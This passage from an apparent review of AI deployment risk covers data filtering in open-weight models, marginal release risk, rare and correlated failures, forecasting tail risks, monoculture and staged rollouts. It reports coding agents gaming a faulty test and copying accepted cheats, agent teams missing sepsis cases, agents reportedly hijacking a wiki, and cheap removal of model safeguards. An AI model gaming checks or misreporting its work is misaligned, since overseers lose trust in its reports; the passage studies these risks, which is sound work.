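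The filtered models did much worse on questions about the dangerous topics and about as well as before on unrelated subjects. O'Brien and colleagues then acted as attackers and trained the models on text about what the filter had removed. The filtered models still resisted after 10,000 rounds and about 300 million tokens (pieces of words) of this training, while safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred rounds. Further training on harmless text didn't restore the missing knowledge either, though it quickly undid one of the safeguards added after training.

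This is strong evidence that filtering makes misuse harder, but it has limits. The attack took about 17 hours on two powerful chips, so a government or a well-funded group could try far harder. The models were small, and the tests measured knowledge, not the ability to make a weapon. A filtered model could also use dangerous information that someone supplied, either in the question or by connecting the model to a search engine. Another safeguard reduced this problem, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the information.

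Results elsewhere have varied. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which one filter did not work when developers applied it to gpt-oss. They conclude that filtering can work well for whole fields of technical knowledge but not for general tendencies, such as a willingness to produce hateful text. It is also unclear how a developer could remove the ability to attack computers without removing the ability to defend them. Filtering also only works for dangers that someone has thought of. A developer could hardly have filtered out sycophancy, for example, because no set of documents contains it.

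If a developer discovers a dangerous ability after training, filtering the training data means training the model again, which can be very expensive for a large model. Removing the ability from the finished model would be much cheaper. In November 2026, Proud and Fram tested several removal methods (*Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, 2026), using harmless stand-ins such as geography facts and programming in one language. They wanted a method that removed only the chosen ability, kept it out when someone retrained the model, and left related skills alone. None of the methods did all three. Some models that no longer answered a direct question could still pick out the right answer when asked another way, and a skill that seemed gone often came back after very little retraining. The models were fairly small, but for now a developer shouldn't rely on such a removal alone when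 deciding whether to release weights.

### How much danger a release adds

Supporters of open release argue that a model should be judged by its marginal risk, the danger it adds beyond what people can already do with existing models and other tools. If three similar models are already downloadable, withholding a fourth protects almost nobody but still deprives people of its benefits. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency, took a similar view in 2024. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* reports the agency's conclusion that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, though the agency also wanted the government to get better at monitoring and acting on the risks.

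OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss-120b give this argument some support. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge. But the leading Chinese open-weight models did about as well, so an attacker could already have downloaded a similar model. OpenAI's researchers still concluded that the release might add some new biological capabilities.

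The relevant comparison for an open-weight model is with models that people can already download. A hosted model with the same score is less dangerous, because its provider can watch for misuse and block users.

Bengio and colleagues warn that a series of releases can raise total risk substantially even if each one looks acceptable. If each of ten releases raises the risk by 5% over the previous level, the total rises by 63%. Each irreversible release also becomes part of the baseline for judging the next, which makes the next easier to justify. A government concerned with total risk would have to compare new models with those available at a fixed earlier date, as well as with last month's.

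The House Homeland Security Committee says that in September 2026 an American developer reported that a new open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete tools for exploiting software flaws about as well as Mythos Preview. Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos Preview five months earlier because of its hacking ability. The committee also says someone could remove the Zhipu model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars.

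This partly supports the marginal-risk argument, because Anthropic's restraint kept such an ability from the public for only a few months. Those months were still of some use, because selected organisations were using the restricted model to find and fix flaws in their own software. But if open-weight models catch up this quickly, one careful company can only delay a danger.

Evidence of actual harm is harder to interpret. The committee describes break-ins at several of South Korea's largest banks in the autumn of 2026. According to public reports, the attacker used an open-source hacking tool that ran on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. This shows that attackers use such models, but the attacker might have succeeded with another tool. Measuring the marginal risk would require knowing what would have happened without the model.

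### What outside researchers can find and fix

Open weights also let far more people look for faults. Bengio and colleagues think this makes it more likely, though not guaranteed, that someone will find a model's flaws. Much of the research on whether repairs hold supports this view. The comparisons of activation steering, the study of what new versions break and the tests of data filtering all used open models, and outsiders could hardly have done this work on a model whose weights they couldn't change.

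Users also benefit directly. A hospital with its own copy of a model can correct a fault that matters to its patients without waiting for the developer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that open-weight models reduce single points of failure. When Anthropic had to switch off Fable 5 in June 2026, its customers lost the model at once. Nobody could have cut off a business running an open-weight model on its own computers, so the lack of a recall protects people from a mistaken shutdown but also prevents a justified one.

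But after someone finds a fault and makes a remedy, the remedy still has to reach the model's users. Outsiders had already found and publicly flagged the 16,977 models that Nguyen and colleagues traced, and thousands of projects still mentioned them. Bengio and colleagues note that attackers can use the same access to study an open-weight model and look for weaknesses in similar closed ones. Privately warning the developer about a serious flaw in an open-weight model doesn't work as it does for a software company, because the developer can't protect existing copies before the flaw becomes public. Outside scrutiny would therefore do more good before the weights are released.

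### Releasing in stages

A staged release, such as one that starts with a period of hosting, provides some of this scrutiny before the irreversible step, in line with Arrow and Fisher's argument. Casper and colleagues recommend research on such strategies because staging a release lets a developer watch for unexpected uses and change the safeguards or the release plan.

Developers can learn a lot by hosting a model for a few months. If people have 1 million conversations a day with it for 90 days and nobody finds a particular harm, then by the rule of three, the harm probably occurs in fewer than about one in 30 million conversations. That holds only if someone would have recognised every case, and OpenAI missed the flattery in its small trial of the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

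A hosted stage also can't show what people will do once they can alter the weights. The developer has to test this separately by removing the safeguards and training the model for harmful purposes, as an attacker would. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss and reported that the altered versions did not reach its threshold for high capability. Such a test gives a rough minimum for what an attacker could achieve, because someone may later find a better method, and nobody will be able to recall the model then.

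Delaying a release for testing also has drawbacks. Open-weight models have recently been less than a year behind the best closed ones, so a model that spends a year in testing may be out of date before anyone can download it. A competitor may also release a similar model without testing it. The cautious developer would then lose some users, but its own release would add less risk because a similar model would already be available.

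Özcan and colleagues would let developers publish the weights of an advanced model only when there is credible evidence that they can manage its risks. That may be a very high bar, because current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe, as the AI researcher David Krueger told Canada's House of Commons in a speech that Zhang quotes. A more workable version would have developers decide before the hosted stage which findings would stop them from publishing the weights, and let an outside evaluator check for those findings. Otherwise, a developer that has already announced a release date will have strong reasons to explain away the findings.

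## Failures that first appear at scale

A hosted trial can reveal only the failures that happen while it runs, and some are unlikely to happen until a model is in very wide use. Tests of ordinary size will probably miss rare failures. Correlated failures occur when many copies of a model, or several similar models, make the same mistake together. Interaction failures occur only when agents or people affect one another, so testing one copy alone can't reveal them. A few incidents can give useful warning of rare failures, but often not of correlated ones. In a group of agents, an incident can itself spread the fault.

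### What a clean test can rule out

Suppose a model fails with probability p each time someone uses it, and one failure doesn't affect the next. The chance that n tests all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. At the 95% confidence level, the highest failure rate consistent with a clean result is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

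A developer that runs 100,000 tests without a failure can rule out only failure rates above about 3 in 100,000. If people use the model 100 million times a day, it could still fail up to 3,000 times a day without contradicting the test results. The true number may be far lower, or zero. But if the model fails once in a million uses, it will fail about 100 times a day, and 100,000 tests have about a 90% chance of finding no failures.

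The rule also limits what small drug trials can show. It assumes that testers recognise every failure and that the tests resemble real use. Developers often test with unusually difficult requests instead, which finds more faults but doesn't show how often they will occur in ordinary use.

Developers can learn best from rare, independent failures, because these happen one at a time. If a model fails once in 100 million uses and people use it 100 million times a day, it fails about once a day. The first few failures harm few people and still give the developer cases to study. Fixing failures after they happen is inadequate if a single failure is catastrophic, and slow if people recognise few of the failures.

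### Forecasting failures that tests never meet

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict such failures before release. A model's answers vary, so it may refuse a request 999 times and comply on the thousandth. For each test request, they estimate the probability of a harmful answer, which they call the elicitation probability. This estimate is useful even if no test produces a harmful answer. They then measure how the highest probabilities rise as the number of requests grows, and extend the trend to larger numbers.

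In an invented example, the most dangerous request in 100 gets a harmful answer one time in 10⁶, and the most dangerous in 1,000 gets one time in 10⁴. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If that continues with each tenfold increase in requests, the most dangerous request in 10,000 will get a harmful answer about one time in 460, and the most dangerous in 100,000 about one time in 60. If p is the most dangerous request's probability of getting a harmful answer, the score −log(−log p) rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of requests. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test.

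The forecasting method was tested on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Forecasts of the risk among 90,000 requests, based on only 900, were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all test sizes, the method underestimated the most dangerous request 34% of the time, while a simpler method that assumed a bell-shaped curve did so 72% of the time. These are good results for a difficult problem, but with a margin as wide as a factor of ten, a forecast of three deaths a year would be compatible with 30.

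The method relies on the test requests and the real ones being of the same kind, and on attackers not adapting. The researchers checked it only for deployments up to 1,000 times as large as the test, but a month at 100 million uses a day is 30,000 times as large as a test of 100,000 requests. Most of their experiments measured the chance of one particular harmful sentence or keyword, because measuring every possible harmful answer would have taken much more computation.

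In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) show what can happen when the first assumption fails. Using real user messages that a filter had marked as toxic, they forecast the highest chance that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried. They explain that a small test may contain no examples of a rare kind of message. The trend then describes only the common kinds, and a better forecasting method can't supply the missing information. They propose training the model so that its worst behaviour follows the trend more closely. On the toxic messages, this cut the squared error of the forecast to about a third, though they tried it only on small models.

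Other researchers study rare harmful answers to a single request. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that can estimate the probability of a harmful answer when it is around 1 in 10,000, using only 500 samples. With 500 ordinary samples, a tester would see no harmful answer 95% of the time. The method draws samples from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, which often gives harmful answers, and then adjusts for how much less likely the real model is to give each one. Testing this way takes far fewer samples, but a developer still has to know which requests to test.

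### When many copies fail together

Suppose 10,000 hospitals each use an AI system that makes a dangerous mistake on one day in 10,000. If the mistakes are independent, about one hospital a day is affected, and the others can learn from it. But if all the hospitals use the same model and a single event triggers the mistake everywhere, no hospital is affected for 27 years on average, and then all 10,000 are affected on the same day. The long-run number of mistakes is the same in both cases, but in the second the hospitals have no smaller incident to learn from first.

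Algorithmic monoculture, named by analogy with planting a single crop, is heavy reliance on one model or on very similar ones. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan with the first formal account, in 2021. They showed that a shared scoring system can look like the best choice to each organisation that uses it, yet leave society worse off than if the organisations had relied on less accurate but independent judges.

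A shared fault doesn't always cause simultaneous failures. If a model gives dangerous advice about an unusual combination of drugs, users will ask about that combination on different days. The provider of a hosted model can then fix the fault for everyone after the first few cases, which is easier than fixing it in ten models. The greater danger comes from events that reach many copies at once, such as a market shock, a false news story or a new attack that spreads online.

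Trading programs face many events of this kind. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) cites the Flash Crash of 2010, when programs that followed similar rules briefly erased nearly $1 trillion in market value. The paper also reports simulations of markets with trading agents built on language models. Two highly capable models from different companies made more similar errors than two weak models from the same company, so buying from more companies didn't solve the problem of similar errors.

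Past incidents are a poor guide to the danger of many AI agents failing at once. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues mathematically that the observable record underrepresents the largest of these joint failures. For example, if a joint failure happens on one trading day in 5,000, a record of 500 days has about a 90% chance of containing none. The paper therefore favours measures that work before the first failure, such as limiting what an agent can trade and using models that really differ from one another.

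### How often different models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 350 models. In one collection of 71, two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, versus 33% for random guessing. In another collection of 349, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Random guessing is a low baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others.

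Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers that each picked a model at random to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of the applicants got no interview anywhere. If each employer had ranked them independently at random, only 0.3% would have got none. Not all of this difference is harm, since good employers would all reject people who can't do the job.

Comparing models in pairs can greatly understate how often they all fail on the same question. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) gave 480 questions to 15 leading models, and all 15 were wrong on 16 of them, or 3.3%. A standard calculation based on the average correlation between pairs had predicted 0.11%, about a thirtieth of that rate. A few of the 16 questions may have had faulty answer keys, but this could hardly explain the whole gap.

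Shared errors also weaken safeguards in which one model checks another. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) used models to judge which of two answers was better. The errors of leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as between different Gemini models (0.40). The average correlation between a leading model and an open-weight one was only 0.07. A weaker model may therefore be a more useful second checker than another leading one, provided it is accurate enough to catch errors.

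Adding more copies of the same model improves a combined forecast very little. N forecasters whose errors have an average correlation of ρ are equivalent to about N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent forecasters. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.68 between agents running on the same model, so ten of them are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters.

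Some evidence conflicts with the finding that better models share more errors. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found that the errors of Claude and Gemini, the most accurate models in the study, were almost unrelated across 62 tasks, with a correlation of 0.12. The errors of a group of less accurate models had a correlation of 0.90.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) raises a more basic objection. Models may fail together because the questions are hard, just as two students who think differently will both tend to fail the hardest questions in an exam. When the researchers adjusted for the difficulty of each question, much of the apparent excess agreement between models disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative. But this adjustment can also hide real monoculture, because it treats a blind spot shared by all the models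 in a study as a difficult question. The researchers couldn't tell whether question difficulty or shared blind spots explained the agreement between the leading models.

When every available model fails on the same case on the same day, the harm is the same whether the models share a blind spot or the case is simply hard. The explanation matters more for the remedy, because switching to another company's model can help with a blind spot but not with a case that is hard for all of them.

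Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, warn against condemning monoculture based on a comparison with crops. They doubt, for instance, that monoculture makes people more likely to be shut out of every opportunity. Their objection is reasonable for hiring, where one consistent and accurate model might be better than many poor ones, but it is less reassuring for systems that can all act on the same false signal within minutes.

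### Cheating that spreads between agents

Identical agents can also do badly because each choice affects the others. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), agents learned that one of two services was working again. Choosing that service was reasonable for any single agent, but when all of them chose it, they left the other idle and completed fewer jobs than if each had picked between the two at random in the right proportion.

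*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments, with about 20,000 agents, on how one agent's cheating affects others. The agents had to write programs, but one of the tests for each program was faulty, so every correct program failed it. The instructions told agents not to write code just to satisfy a test and to report the problem if they couldn't do the task properly. 7% of agents cheated when working alone.

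Agents in teams could read a record of their teammates' work. Among those that saw a cheat the system had accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Most experiments used a single OpenAI model, and results varied between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so which models cheat more may depend on the task.

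Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours. One planted agent in each network cheated in every round. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When honest agents stayed silent, the share that cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds.

The first incident is easy to see here, but that doesn't give much protection, because other agents also see it and learn to cheat from it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat in the record copied it. An organisation that detects and labels a bad action may still spread it by leaving it where other agents can read it. Vaid suggests testing whether deleting a rejected cheat from the record would stop the copying.

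Early warnings from honest agents worked much better than late ones. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one that the record had labelled as accepted. In another experiment, one unlabelled cheat led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when there was no warning, 12 when there was one and 2 when there were two. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, and giving agents a way to get a mistaken acceptance reversed.

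These experiments probably exaggerate how often such outbreaks begin, since Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test. The habit didn't always last, and when the agents in the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 cheated. But it did carry over in a separate experiment, where agents got a second problem in the same conversation. There, 70% of the agents shown an accepted cheat during the first problem cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those who weren't shown one.

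### Teams in which nobody takes charge

A team can also act less safely than a single agent even when no member does anything forbidden. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep costs down, but the researchers had made it impossible to do both. They compared one agent with a team of a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model.

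With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and only about one and five points with two less capable models. But on another task, recommending news articles while avoiding misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of one agent, or even from tests of the same team on a different task.

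The main cause in the sepsis task was diffusion of responsibility. Each programmer worked on one part, so the teams were less likely to test the whole program, notice that it was missing patients or try to fix it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap in the sepsis task, but much less of the gap in the news task.

The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, an agent responsible for the whole program and able to change any part of it. This usually brought teams close to the single agent's level of safety. Asking agents to review one another's work or giving them a group chat didn't reliably help.

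Problems can also arise when each agent works for a different person. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams in which every user had their own agent with a single coordinator that served everybody. In one of four simulated settings, where users shared a limited computing budget, teams running on Claude Opus 5 achieved 30% of the best possible result, while the coordinator achieved 64%. As the teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything at all fell from 66% to 10%, a decline of which a trial with four users would have shown little sign.

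The remedies depended on the setting. Adding a leader helped with the computing budget but hardly at all when agents were placing a shared food order or booking a trip, because agents often completed the order before reading a message about what someone needed. When the researchers reran failed cases with Opus 5, 46% succeeded without any change and 73% succeeded when the software made the agent read its messages first. In a simulated clinic, clearer instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 71% to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%.

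Group failures like these may be easy to fix, since none of the remedies required retraining a model. But they are harder to trace, because an investigator who checks each agent separately may find nothing wrong. Detection can also be slow. Paliskara and colleagues cite news reports that OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki in the spring of 2026, a hijacking the public learned about only in September.

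### What staged rollouts and simulations can catch

The provider of a hosted model can use a staged rollout, giving a new version to a small share of users and watching for trouble before widening the release. Suppose a fault occurs once in 100,000 uses of a model with 100 million uses a day. A release to 1% of users would cause ten failures a day instead of 1,000, and the provider could withdraw the new version before most users see it.

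Releasing a model to a small share of users first is a strong reply to the worry about rare failures, though it has limits. If a model is used 100 million times a day, a week-long trial with 1% of users covers 7 million uses. If nobody finds a failure in that time, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 43 failures a day after full release. If people recognise only 1% of failures, the bound rises to about 4,300. A longer trial would lower that bound, but better recognition can lower it much more.

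Simulation can find some problems before anyone uses a new model. OpenAI takes recent conversations with an older model, removes the last answer and has the new model write a replacement. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tested this method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. When the frequency of a bad behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time. OpenAI's usual tests with difficult prompts were right 54% of the time, little better than chance. Models also identified the simulated conversations as tests much less often than they did conventional evaluations.

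The forecasts of exact rates were less reliable. For GPT-5.4, they were no better overall than assuming that every rate would match the previous model's, partly because many rates barely changed. One form of reward hacking was 21 times as common after release as the simulation had predicted. Most of the largest errors came from imperfect copies of the model's tools, such as web search, and engineers may be able to improve those copies.

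*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that this kind of simulation also loses precision as failures become rarer. Williams and colleagues set their threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour at about 0.003% of conversations, which is 3,000 cases a day at 100 million daily conversations. Smaller simulations work better as a first filter. According to *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), the digital bank Nubank runs batches of 100 simulated customer conversations in under ten minutes, then evaluates promising changes with real customers. A clean batch of 100 rules out only failure rates above about 3%, but that is enough to catch a badly broken update.

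Correlated failures are harder to expose through a staged rollout, because the event that triggers them has to happen during the trial, and a market crash, for example, may not come for years. A provider can simulate a crash or feed the same false story to thousands of agents, but somebody has to think of the right event to test. One company's caution also doesn't limit the damage if its competitors' models are already in full use and make the same mistake.

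Trials that choose individual users at random, as is usual, can miss failures that arise when agents interact. If a provider gives a new version to a random 1% of users, two agents that meet will both be running it only about once in 10,000 meetings. The provider would learn more about these failures by giving the new version to whole teams or companies, including some as large as the groups that will eventually use it. It can still choose those groups at random.
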